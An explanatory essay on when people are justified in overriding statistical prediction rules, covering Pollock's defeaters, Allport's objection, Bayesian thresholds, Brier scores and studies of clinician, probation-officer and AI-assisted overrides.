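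In the familiar case, then, the inference is robust because it draws on extensive everyday experience of injured people. At home, seeing one man in a cast at the cinema would hardly change the forecast, because he would be a single exception among a great many injured people who stayed in. The visitor to the strange society has no comparable experience to weigh against the sightings.

The same experience resolves the problem of overlapping classes, because hardly anyone in a cast goes to the cinema, whatever their age or specialty and however introverted they are. The clinician in the Jones case is more like the visitor.

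### Removing a reason and supporting the opposite

A good reason to distrust a forecast may not be a reason to make the opposite one. Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeaters, or pieces of information that oblige someone to withdraw a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true.

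In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater for the belief that they all are. Then Simon, who is very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. This warning is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support that Herbert's report provided. Simon has given no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert might still be right by accident.

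The broken leg undermines the forecast based on the three items, because the sample showed how such people behave when they can walk. It also supports the opposite forecast, because people in casts stay at home. Many facts that clinicians offer as exceptions only undermine the forecast. Suppose the sociologist learns that the professor filled in the introversion questionnaire as a joke. The score is now worthless, and so is the .90 that depended on it, but the sociologist has no new reason to expect the professor to stay at home. The sociologist should drop the score and use the rate for people of the professor's age and specialty, which might be 70% or 95%.

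A psychologist who finds that a patient took a test in a second language the patient understood poorly is justified in ignoring the result. But the discovery doesn't justify predicting the opposite, or make the psychologist's own impression of the patient any more accurate. Without the test, the best forecast may come from a simpler statistic, such as the share of all similar patients who recover.

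New information can also restore a forecast. If Herbert's report was the only reason to doubt that all swans are white, Simon's warning makes that belief reasonable again. Similarly, if a nurse explains that the doctor has confused two patients with the same surname, the sociologist can go back to the 90% forecast, even though the nurse knows nothing about the professor's taste in films.

Pollock's distinction helps less when there are good reasons on both sides. In another of his examples, a man comes into a windowless room and says it is raining outside, then a second man comes in and says it is not. Pollock thinks the people in the room should believe whichever man is significantly more reliable, and form no belief about the weather if the two are equally reliable. But he admits that the basic theory treats all reasons as equally good, and that a 1995 attempt to add degrees of strength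 was a mistake. A clinician's exception usually sets a moderately good reason against a fairly reliable formula, and settling that conflict requires estimating how strong each is.

### Allport's objection

The argument so far has assumed that we can use group rates to judge individuals, and that a particular fact can change the judgment. The psychologist Gordon Allport rejected the first assumption in 1942. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport called it a fatal mistake to infer that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, that delinquent is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and someone who knew all the causes at work could predict which, barring accidents in the environment. He concluded, in a passage Recht quotes, that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial".

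If a formula's figure had no bearing on an individual patient, clinicians would never need an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, to justify overriding it.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors in 1952 by asking how, if every patient is unique, a doctor can base treatment on what happened to other patients. Clinicians choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, whether in two or three cases or in twenty, so the complaint would undermine clinical experience as much as statistics. Hill's reply doesn't quite show that all clinical reasoning is a kind of counting, since a doctor can also work out what a drug will do from knowledge of how the body functions. Recht places Meehl between Allport and Hill, but closer to Hill.

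In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl used Russian roulette to answer the claim that group statistics have no bearing on single events. In their example, someone has to play once and may choose between a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it and another with five. The chance of death is one in six with the first gun and five in six with the second. Although the game is a unique event for the player, nobody considers the choice of gun arbitrary, as it would be if the statistics had no bearing on it.

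The example also answers Allport's point about certainty. Once the cylinder has stopped turning, the chamber in line with the barrel either holds a bullet or does not, so the player's fate is as fixed as Allport supposed the delinquent's to be. But the player does not know which it is, so "one in six" is still the right guide. A forecaster who acted on Allport's view without the knowledge of causes it requires would do badly. If the forecaster declared 80% of the delinquents certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to, but could not tell them apart, the average Brier score would be .32, twice as bad as the .16 from giving each of them a probability of .80.

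The 2005 retrospective *Clinical versus statistical prediction* judged that nobody since 1954 had significantly improved on Meehl's defence of applying group figures to individuals.

But the roulette reply depends on there being no doubt about the reference class. The player knows how many chambers and bullets there are, and has no other information. Recht describes a range of cases, from blackjack in an honest casino, where everyone accepts the statistics, to surgery on a condition that no one has treated before. The delinquent falls somewhere in between. Besides coming from a broken home, this delinquent has an age, a school record and perhaps a new job, and each of these could place the delinquent in a different group with a different rate. The revolvers show that a group figure can guide a decision about one person, but not that 80% is the right figure for this delinquent.

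Narrowing the class until it contains only the delinquent also doesn't help. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that this is inconsistent, because a reference class is useful only if it is general, and a class with one member is not. It contains no earlier cases from which to calculate a rate. Knowing every cause, which was Allport's ideal, would require a theory of the person, and no psychologist has one that would allow such predictions.

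Allport was still right that the 80% is not a property of the delinquent in the way that height is. It describes what someone who knows only about the broken home can expect, and someone who knows more may reasonably give a different figure for the same delinquent. A Russian roulette player who sees a bullet in the chamber about to fire should no longer put the chance that the gun fires at one in six. But the player has a specific reason to abandon that figure, and by Allport's argument any clinician could depart from the statistics, even one who has seen nothing unusual.

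## How strong the evidence for an exception must be

A clinician may have a specific reason to depart from the statistics, but the reason may be too weak to justify doing so. How strong it must be depends mainly on how certain the rule's forecast was, and simple arithmetic gives the threshold.

### One forecast and one fact

The calculation is easiest with odds. A forecast of .90 means that nine such people go to the cinema for every one who stays at home, so the odds of going are 9 to 1. In general, a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, then takes a single multiplication:

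new odds of going = old odds of going × P(fact | goes) / P(fact | stays at home)

The fraction is how common the fact is among people who go, divided by how common it is among people who stay in. A forecast of .90 means the odds of going are 9 to 1, so the fact must be nine times as common among those who stay in, making the fraction 1/9, to bring the odds down to even. For a forecast of .75, where the odds are 3 to 1, it need only be three times as common.

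Suppose a cast is 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go to the cinema. The odds of going fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 100, and the forecast falls from 90% to about 8%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of a million people like the professor, 900,000 go to the cinema tonight and 100,000 do not. If one in 100,000 of the first group has a leg in a cast, and one in 1,000 of the second, then nine people in casts go and 100 stay at home. The chance that someone in a cast goes is 9 in 109, or about 8%.

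| Rule's forecast | Factor needed to reach .50 | Factor needed to reach .10 |
|---|---|---|
| .55 | 1.2 | 11 |
| .75 | 3 | 27 |
| .90 | 9 | 81 |
| .99 | 99 | 891 |

A fact that is twice as common among those who stay in as among those who go out would lower a forecast of .55 that someone will go out to about .38 and reverse the prediction. It would lower a forecast of .90 only to about .82.

Only the ratio matters, so an extremely rare fact can be as useless as the professor's green umbrella. Clinicians who defend an exception by stressing how unusual the patient is have shown only that the formula's sample probably contained nobody similar. To override the .75 forecast for the veteran Jones, they would need reason to think that trouble with mother-figures is at least three times as common among veterans for whom the forecast is wrong as among those for whom it is right.

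### Facts that the rule already counts

The factor has to come from people for whom the rule makes the same forecast, because a factor taken from the whole population may include information the rule has already used.

In a hypothetical population, half of all prisoners reoffend, and unemployment is three times as common among those who do. A parole rule that accounts for unemployment therefore gives an unemployed man odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, of reoffending. If an officer then notices that the man has no job, treats this as a further bad sign, and multiplies the odds by three again, they rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, although the officer has learned nothing new. Swets, Dawes and Monahan warn in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact. In this example, the impact of unemployment exactly doubles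 on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding.

Few officers would make such an obvious mistake, but partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose the officer learns that the man has just been evicted, which the rule does not record. Reoffenders in general are four times as likely as non-reoffenders to have been evicted, but mostly because people without jobs are more likely to lose their homes. Among unemployed men, reoffenders are only one and a half times as likely to have been evicted. The correct forecast is then about 82%, while an officer who used the factor of four would forecast 92%.

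Statistical methods for building rules correct for this overlap by weighting each item only by what it adds to the others. People have to make this correction in their heads. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of disease, sometimes with an AI system's estimate and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI had used only the X-ray, which the radiologists could also see.

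The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. In the model that best described the radiologists' answers, they gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen in the image themselves. The first mistake alone could only have reduced the benefit of the AI's help. The second can make a forecast worse than it would have been without help, and the radiologists were in fact less accurate with the AI's help than without it when the AI was uncertain. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

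The clinical history helped because it contained information the AI did not have. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. A radiologist who took the cough into account was therefore not double-counting evidence the AI had already used.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how the harm from double-counting depends on how much evidence a person and an AI share. The person in the model treats the AI's recommendation as if it rested on separate evidence. For example, a physician might not realize that a recommendation already reflects certain test results, and count them again. When the overlap is small, the person still gains from seeing the recommendation. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently good one improves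 them. When it is large, the person should decide alone or leave the decision to the AI, depending on how good the AI is. An ideal reasoner could never lose by seeing an informative recommendation, so the loss comes entirely from how the person combines the evidence.

An officer considering an override can ask whether the new fact would still help distinguish reoffenders from others among men with the same score. A leg in a cast obviously adds information to a prediction based on age and introversion, since neither is closely related to fractures. It is far less clear whether most worrying details in a prisoner's file add information beyond the score.

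### From one case to a policy

Anyone with permission to override a rule will do it more than once, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Suppose that a rule makes yes-or-no forecasts and errs in a share e of cases. A person overrides a share s of its errors, making them correct, and a share q of its correct forecasts, making them errors. The hit rate becomes

(1 − e) + e × s − (1 − e) × q

and overriding raises it only if

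e × s > (1 − e) × q

Suppose a person corrects 20% of the rule's errors and spoils 5% of its correct forecasts, so that s = .20 and q = .05. If the rule is right 90% of the time, 10,000 cases contain 1,000 errors and 9,000 correct forecasts. The person corrects 200 errors but spoils 450 correct forecasts, and the hit rate drops to 87.5%. With a rule that is right 75% of the time, the same person would correct 500 errors and spoil 375 correct forecasts, and the hit rate would rise to 76.25%.

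| Rule's hit rate | Errors repaired per 10,000 cases | Correct forecasts spoiled | Hit rate with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 500 | 375 | 76.25% |
| 80% | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| 90% | 200 | 450 | 87.5% |
| 95% | 100 | 475 | 91.25% |
| 99% | 20 | 495 | 94.25% |

This person has some skill, since they are four times as likely to override a wrong forecast as a right one. The condition above can also be written as s/q > (1 − e)/e, where the right-hand side is the odds that the rule is correct. Those odds are 9 to 1 for the 90% rule and 3 to 1 for the 75% rule, so a factor of four is large enough for the 75% rule but too small for the 90% rule. The person's wish to override is evidence against the forecast, and it has to pass the same test as a cast or an eviction.

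The more accurate the rule, then, the fewer overrides are justified. Overrides raise the hit rate only if more than half of them are right, and an override can be right only when the rule is wrong. If a rule errs in 10% of cases, a person who overrides more than 20% of its forecasts will lower the hit rate, even if they catch every error. A person who catches only a fifth of the errors must override less than 4% of cases to raise the hit rate. Professionals who depart from a formula in every third case can't improve on it if it is right more than about 83% of the time.

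The remedy is to override the rule only when the evidence for an exception is strongest. Suppose the person in the example gives up every doubtful override, and now corrects only 5% of the 90% rule's errors but spoils just one in 1,000 of its correct forecasts. In 10,000 cases, the person corrects 50 errors and introduces nine, for a hit rate of about 90.4%. The person leaves 150 more errors uncorrected than before, but is now more accurate than the rule instead of much less accurate.

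People find this hard to accept because the errors they could have corrected are easier to remember than the correct forecasts they would have spoiled. Grove and Meehl criticize opponents of formulas for looking only at the mistakes an override would have prevented, and quote the nineteenth-century logician Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". Records often have the same gap. When a parole board overrides a favourable forecast and keeps a prisoner in prison, nobody finds out whether that prisoner would have reoffended, so the board can't count the correct forecasts it overrode.

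None of this proves that people fail the test, since s and q could take any values. But in the few settings that Dawes and colleagues knew of in 1993, people who saw a model's forecast and tried to improve on it did worse than the model alone.

### When the forecast is a probability

A hit rate treats forecasts of .55 and .99 alike, as long as both are on the right side of one half. The Brier score, used earlier to compare broad and narrow reference classes, also takes account of how confident the forecaster was. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the modern form:

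Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The score is 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier added the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. In one of his examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would score .21 in the modern form of the score, where lower is better. One who said each time that it would certainly stay dry would be right on seven occasions but score .30, because each of the three misses receives the maximum penalty. Brier thought a little experience would teach forecasters that they gain nothing by using only zeros and ones when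 their skill does not justify such confidence.

Suppose a clinician lowers the forecast probability that the professor will go out from .90 to .05. If the professor stays at home, the squared error falls by .8075, from .81 to .0025. If the professor goes out, it rises by .8925, from .01 to .9025. The change therefore reduces the expected squared error only if the probability that the professor stays at home is more than .8925/(.8075 + .8925), or about 52.5%.

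There is a simple reason for this figure. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first part, and the second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. Replacing one forecast with another is therefore an improvement whenever the new one is closer to the true chance. The midpoint between .90 and .05 is .475, so replacing .90 with .05 is an improvement only if the professor's true chance of going is below .475.

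Being right 52.5% of the time is a demanding standard here because, under the rule, only 10% of people like the professor stay at home. Raising that chance from 10% to 52.5% takes a fact about ten times as common among those who stay in as among those who go out. A clinician who overrides a forecast of .90 for reasons that would fit one patient in three will be wrong far more often than right.

Passing the threshold also doesn't make .05 a good forecast. If 55% of the people whose forecasts the clinician overrides stay at home, the clinician's forecast of .05 scores about .41 on average and the rule's forecast of .90 scores .45. A forecast of .45 would score about .25. Most of the possible gain comes from reflecting how uncertain the case is, which neither the clinician's forecast nor the rule's does.

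### Partial adjustment and doubtful facts

Many facts justify changing a forecast without reversing it. A fact that is three times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go lowers the probability that the professor will go from .90 to .75. A yes-or-no forecast should still be yes, but a probability forecast should change to .75. Its average squared error would then be .1875, compared with .21 if it stayed at .90 and about .68 if it changed to .05.

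Moving the forecast halfway is cruder, but it needs less evidence than a full override. Halfway between .90 and .05 is .475, and moving there improves the expected score if the professor has more than about a 31% chance of staying at home, compared with 52.5% for a full override. Small changes also do less harm when they are mistaken, because the penalty grows with the square of the forecast's distance from the truth. A forecast that is .40 away is penalized 16 times as much as one that is .10 away.

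Blattberg and Hoch recommended this kind of compromise for business forecasts in 1990, in a formula Dawes and colleagues quote as "50% model and 50% manager". The managers had inside information that the models lacked. Dawes and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't show whether a model with the same information would have done better still. Equal weights also work poorly for a real broken leg, because they would give the professor in the hip cast almost an even chance of going out. They would also give a manager's mere hunch as much weight as the cast.

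Doubt about the fact itself is another reason to stop partway. If t is the chance that a report is true, the forecast should be

t × (forecast if true) + (1 − t) × (forecast if false)

If a professor has an 8% chance of going to the cinema with a leg in a cast and a 90% chance without one, a report of a broken leg lowers the forecast below 50% only if the report has at least a 49% chance of being true. When the reported fact is rare, a source has to be very reliable to reach that level. A program that searched people's messages for signs of a broken leg might find every real case but also flag 1% of everyone else. In the population of a million described earlier, it would flag the 109 people in casts and about 10,000 people without one. Only about 1% of its reports would be true, and 89% of the people it flagged would go to the cinema. A report from a family doctor who has examined the leg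 is much more likely to be true, because doctors hardly ever report a fracture in a healthy leg.

When a fact and its link to the outcome are both uncertain, they may not justify reversing the forecast, even if each is more likely than not. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Jones has the supposed problem, and that the formula's forecast fails for 60% of veterans who have it and 25% of those who don't. The chance that it fails for Jones is .60 × .60 + .40 × .25, or 46%, so the forecast is still more likely to be right than wrong.

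### When one error is worse than the other

The thresholds so far are based on the assumption that all errors are equally bad, which is seldom true. Swets and colleagues describe two cut-offs for following up a mammogram, a strict one at a 5% chance of cancer and a lenient one at 2%. In their illustration, the strict cut-off catches 80 of every 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. The lenient one catches 95 but raises 50 false alarms. If 5% of the women have cancer, the lenient cut-off finds 75 more cancers among 10,000 women and causes 2,850 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra cancer found. The lenient cut-off is better only if missing one cancer is worse than raising 38 false alarms.

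Swets and colleagues give a general formula for how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker should act. If all that matters is the harm from each kind of error, it comes to this:

factor needed = (odds that the condition is absent) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the last term is 1 and the thresholds are the same as before. If a miss is twice as bad, half as much evidence is enough. People often keep the same cut-off when the consequences of an error change. Manufacturers set the cut-offs for some early HIV tests when laboratories used the tests to screen donated blood. The cut-offs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose patients, although a false alarm now meant frightening a healthy person instead of throwing away a pint of good blood.

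When one kind of error is worse than the other, a fact can change the best action without changing which outcome is more likely. In an example that Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave in 1989, new information lowers a probability from .8 to .6. The outcome is still more likely than not, so someone who only wants to make as many correct forecasts as possible would not change this one. But if .8 was a prisoner's chance of not reoffending, and the parole board releases only people whose chance is above .7, the board should now refuse parole. A fact only 1.7 times as common among reoffenders as among other prisoners would lower the chance from .8 to .7, whereas a fact would have to be four times as common to lower it to .5.

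A policy of overriding the rule can also be justified even if it lowers the hit rate, because some errors do more harm than others. The person who corrected 200 of the 90% rule's errors and spoiled 450 of its correct forecasts did more good than harm if the average error corrected was more than 2.25 times as bad as the average error caused. A doctor who overrides only to admit patients the rule would send home might well meet that condition. But if the harm from each kind of error is the same for every patient, the rule needs a new cut-off, as in the earlier chest-pain example, and the doctor's overrides then have to improve on the corrected rule.

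Swets and colleagues suggest that a patient's direct threat against a named victim may be a broken leg in the prediction of violence. Such threats are too rare to appear as an item in the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or in a newer rule based on more than 900 patients leaving psychiatric hospitals. Of the patients whom the newer rule placed in its low-risk group, 4% committed a violent act within 20 weeks, so the odds against violence were 24 to 1. A threat would have to be 24 times as common among the violent patients in that group as among the others to make violence as likely as not. But if failing to prevent an attack is four times as bad as keeping a harmless patient in hospital, staff should act once the chance of violence passes 20%, and a threat would need to be only about six times as common. Because threats are so rare, staff have to estimate this ratio from general experience,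 and Swets and colleagues report that people in the field disagree about whether a threat is like a broken leg.

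## What happens when clinicians and probation officers override

Only studies of people who were free to override a statistical rule can show whether their overrides are as good as the arithmetic requires. In the earliest of these studies, researchers already knew the right answer to every case, and the participants' decisions could not affect it.

### Experiments with known answers

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied how to tell psychosis from neurosis using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. His rule adds a patient's scores on three of its scales, subtracts the scores on two others and compares the result with a cut-off. It was right for 70% of patients. Goldberg also gave the rule's output to judges, who could use it however they liked. None of them matched the rule's accuracy, although any of them could have done so by always copying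 its answer.

Leli and Filskov found much the same in the diagnosis of brain dysfunction. Their rule was right in 83% of new cases. Clinicians were right in 58% to 63% of cases on their own, and in 68% to 75% when they also had the rule's result. Seeing the result helped them, but they would have done better by always following it. If the diagnosis is a simple yes or no, clinicians who scored 75% instead of 83% changed eight more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right in every 100 cases. For example, if they overrode the rule in 20 of those cases, they were right in only six.

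Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment on baseball that copied Goldberg's design. Participants had to identify winners of the National League's most valuable player award between 1940 and 1961. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. People who knew little about baseball did better than people who knew a lot, apparently because they used the rule more often. Both groups averaged fewer than 14 correct answers, the score they would have got by always using the rule.

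The judges in such experiments may still see something that the rule misses. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, re-examined the diagnosis of psychosis from the MMPI, where earlier researchers had found some accuracy in the judges' opinions that no weighted sum of the scales could reproduce. Ganzach identified the patterns the judges used and showed that these patterns helped predict the diagnosis. This is an exception to the usual finding that only the weighted-sum part of a judgment is accurate. It does little to support overriding, though, because a pattern that someone has written down can be added to the formula.

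In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl called the research on overrides limited. They concluded that people who are free to depart from a statistical rule see too many exceptions to it. They thought that people who overrode the rule more sparingly might do better than the rule alone, but nobody had tested that idea properly.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment with a similar design and a much more accurate rule. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI system's diagnosis and could then change their own. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104, and their own final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Professors of otology were right in 11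 of their 26 rejections and junior residents in 8 of 48.

The clinicians had some skill at spotting the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in 4% of the cases where they accepted its advice and in at least 32% of those where they rejected it. But the clinicians' own diagnoses were wrong in 71 of the 104 cases where they rejected the advice. If the AI was right in more than 33 of those 71, the clinicians would have done better to accept its advice every time. It is uncertain whether the AI was right that often, because there were several possible diseases and the clinician and the AI could both be wrong.

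### Federal supervision in the United States

Probation offices have far larger records of overrides. Federal probation officers in the United States supervise people who are serving a sentence of probation or have left federal prison. They score each person on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items about criminal record, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social ties and attitudes. The total score, from 0 to 18, places the person at one of four risk levels (low, low/moderate, moderate or high). The level guides how closely officers supervise the person.

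An officer who thinks the level is wrong can change it with a supervisor's approval. Official policy names four groups for whom an override may be suitable: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An override for any other reason is "discretionary", and the officer has to justify it in writing.

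Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level of 27,480 of them (10.6%), and raised it in about 99% of these cases. Among the people with overrides, the number at the high level rose from 33 under the PCRA to 17,001 after the officers' changes. Yet 15.0% of the people with overrides had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample.

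Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC. This is the chance that a risk score ranks a randomly chosen person who has a new arrest above a randomly chosen person who does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Type of override | People | New arrest within two years | AUC of original levels | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 13.6% | .66 | .51 |
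| Other policy | 1,931 | 23.8% | .63 | .60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | .67 | .63 |
| All | 27,480 | 15.0% | .67 | .56 |

The sex-offence overrides caused most of the loss in predictive accuracy. Officers moved 93% of this group to the high level, and a level that nearly everyone shares cannot separate people who will have a new arrest from those who won't. Discretionary overrides, which are a better test of the officers' judgment, reduced accuracy less. Leaving aside two very small groups, the arrest rates at these people's original levels were 7%, 21% and 29%. After the overrides, the rates were 8% for low/moderate, 18% for moderate and 22% for high, so the levels still separated people by risk, but less well than before.

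These AUCs are limited because they compare people with overrides only with each other. If officers had moved all of them up by exactly one level, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same, whether or not anyone deserved the move. A fuller test would also include the people whose levels the officers left alone. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) provides one for an earlier group of 58,524 people, who were followed for a year.

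| Original level | New arrest, level unchanged | New arrest, moved to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

People whom officers moved to the high level had new arrests at almost exactly the rate their original scores implied. A calculation from the study's arrest rates shows that the overrides lowered the AUC for all 58,524 people from about .70 to about .67. The loss is modest mainly because officers left 91% of the levels unchanged.

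The few downward overrides had better results. Of the 62 people officers moved from low/moderate to low, four had a new arrest (6.5%), compared with 10.9% of those who stayed at low/moderate. With such small numbers, two more arrests would have removed most of the difference.

In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues also matched people with overrides to people without them who had similar scores, ages and backgrounds. They report that the odds of a new arrest were 57% lower for people with overrides. The calculation holds the final risk level fixed, so it compares someone whom an officer moved from low to high with someone whose score was already high. The result confirms that people who are moved up don't behave like the others at their new level, but it does not show that officers picked out people who were safer than others with the same score.

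The officers' written reasons help explain the poor results. Officers cited drug or alcohol problems in 25% of the discretionary overrides that the researchers could classify, failure to comply with conditions in 12% and criminal history in 10%. The PCRA already measures all three. In total, more than half of the reasons repeated factors that the PCRA measures, which Cohen and colleagues call double-counting.

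Many of the officers' notes stressed how severe the drug problem was. The officers could argue that a short item on drug use does not distinguish an occasional user from someone with a long, untreated addiction. If they did know something the item missed, their discretionary levels should have been more accurate than the original ones.

### Canada and Ohio

The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which many Canadian agencies use, includes a section for overrides. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2021) count slightly more than 20 studies of overrides with various tools. Practitioners overrode the tool in 6.5% to 16.5% of adult cases and 7% to 59% of youth cases.

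For adults, *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that overrides made the LS/CMI less accurate, especially for people convicted of sex offences. Assessors also relied on characteristics unrelated to risk. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found similar results for Ontario's version of the tool, the LSI-OR. Wormith worked on both studies and their samples may overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence.

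*Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) studied the youth version of the tool in Québec and found no gain in accuracy from overrides. Cohen and colleagues review further studies, including Guay and Parent's of Canadian adults, Schmidt and colleagues' of Canadian youth, and McCafferty's of a different tool used with young people in Ohio.

| Study | People | Share overridden | Accuracy after overrides |
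|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues, adults, sex offences | 1,905 | 35.1% | Lower |
| Wormith and colleagues, adults, other offences | 24,245 | 15.1% | Lower |
| Orton and colleagues, adults | 40,539 | 15.4% | Generally lower |
| Guay and Parent, adults | 3,646 | 6.5% | Lower |
| Schmidt and colleagues, youth, sex offences | 204 | 74% | Lower |
| Schmidt and colleagues, youth, other offences | 184 | 41.6% | Lower |
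| Parent and colleagues, youth | 597 | 32.5% | No higher |
| McCafferty, youth | 11,008 | 7% | No clear change |

These studies offer only weak support for the idea that practitioners who rarely override do better. In Ohio, where practitioners overrode 7% of cases, accuracy fell by too little to rule out chance. Frechette and Lussier mention one study in which practitioners overrode only 2.7% of cases and improved the LSI-OR's predictions, but that was just 19 people. The practitioners Guay and Parent studied overrode a slightly smaller share of cases than Ohio's, but their overrides lowered accuracy among the people whose levels they changed.

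Guay and Parent's study is also unusual because most of the overrides, 144 out of 237, lowered the risk level. In the Ontario data, 94% of overrides raised it, which is odd if overrides are meant for broken-leg cases. Orton and colleagues give the example of a woman whose score is high but who is physically incapacitated, which is a reason to lower her level. Injury, grave illness and death can make a new crime almost impossible, but hardly any fact makes one almost certain, so overrides that rest on near certainties should mostly lower the level.

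Some overrides may have more to do with the cut-offs than with the person. Frechette and Lussier report that overrides tend to cluster among people whose scores are a point or so from the next category. Someone with 9 points on the PCRA is classed as low/moderate and someone with 10 as moderate, although their risks are probably almost the same. An officer has some reason to move the person with 9 points up, but the same reason applies to everyone with that score.

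### Whether closer supervision hides good overrides

An officer's override can change what happens next, whereas a clinician's diagnosis cannot change what is in an image. Someone moved to a higher level sees the officer more often and may get treatment. If this prevents the crime that the officer feared, a correct override will look like a false alarm.

Dawes and colleagues discuss the same problem in a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, where the clinicians' predictions might have been better than they looked because staff took precautions with patients who seemed dangerous. Untrained high-school students later made the same predictions as the clinicians. That casts doubt on the value of the clinicians' training but does not answer the objection, since the students' predictions might also have come true without the precautions. Dawes and colleagues complain that defenders of clinical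 judgment need a new such explanation for every study and have no data to support any of them.

Cohen and colleagues reply to the objection by noting that 15.0% of the people with overrides had a new arrest, whether they are sorted by their original levels or their adjusted ones. They take this to show that the overrides only reshuffled the same cases. But both figures describe the same 27,480 people under the supervision they actually received, so they would be equal even if closer supervision had prevented thousands of arrests. Settling the matter would require knowing how many arrests there would have been without the overrides, which nobody observed.

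The 2016 study gives a better answer. Overrides changed how officers treated people. Those moved from low to high had 3.1 contacts a month, including the officer's contacts with their families or employers, compared with 1.1 for people who stayed at low and 3.3 for people whose scores put them at high. Among low-scoring people, 55% of those with overrides received treatment under the probation office's contracts, compared with 10% of those without.

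People whom officers moved from low to high risk received similar supervision to people who started at high risk, yet 4.2% of the first group had a new arrest, compared with 32.0% of the second. If the two groups had been equally risky, as the officers judged, similar supervision should have produced similar arrest rates. Supervision can explain the gap only if it worked far better on the people with overrides.

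Supervision could hide a smaller success. The people officers moved up may have been somewhat riskier than others with the same score, and the extra attention may have brought their arrest rate back down. How much it could have hidden depends on how well supervision works. Supervision could also raise the arrest rate, because an officer who visits more often has more chances to discover a crime.

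*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, written in October 2023 and published online in March 2026) studies people who left prison on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision. The analysis covers 8,352 people with scores next to a cut-off. Officers chose a stricter level than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and a more lenient one for 941.

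After adjusting for differences in background, Assamidanov and Powell found that parolees whose officers overrode the algorithm to supervise them more closely were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years. The rearrest rate was 62% among parolees whose officers followed the algorithm. Overrides that loosened supervision made no clear difference. They conclude that officers are good at identifying who will benefit from closer supervision and can safely relax it for others.

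The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem. Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were matched with officers at random, which would allow a strong test comparing the parolees of officers who often override with those of officers who seldom do. But their main regression compares parolees who received overrides with those who did not, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. They argue that any bias works against their finding, since officers are stricter with people they consider dangerous. Parolees with stricter overrides did have more convictions for violence. But they were also about a year older on average and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again for any offence.

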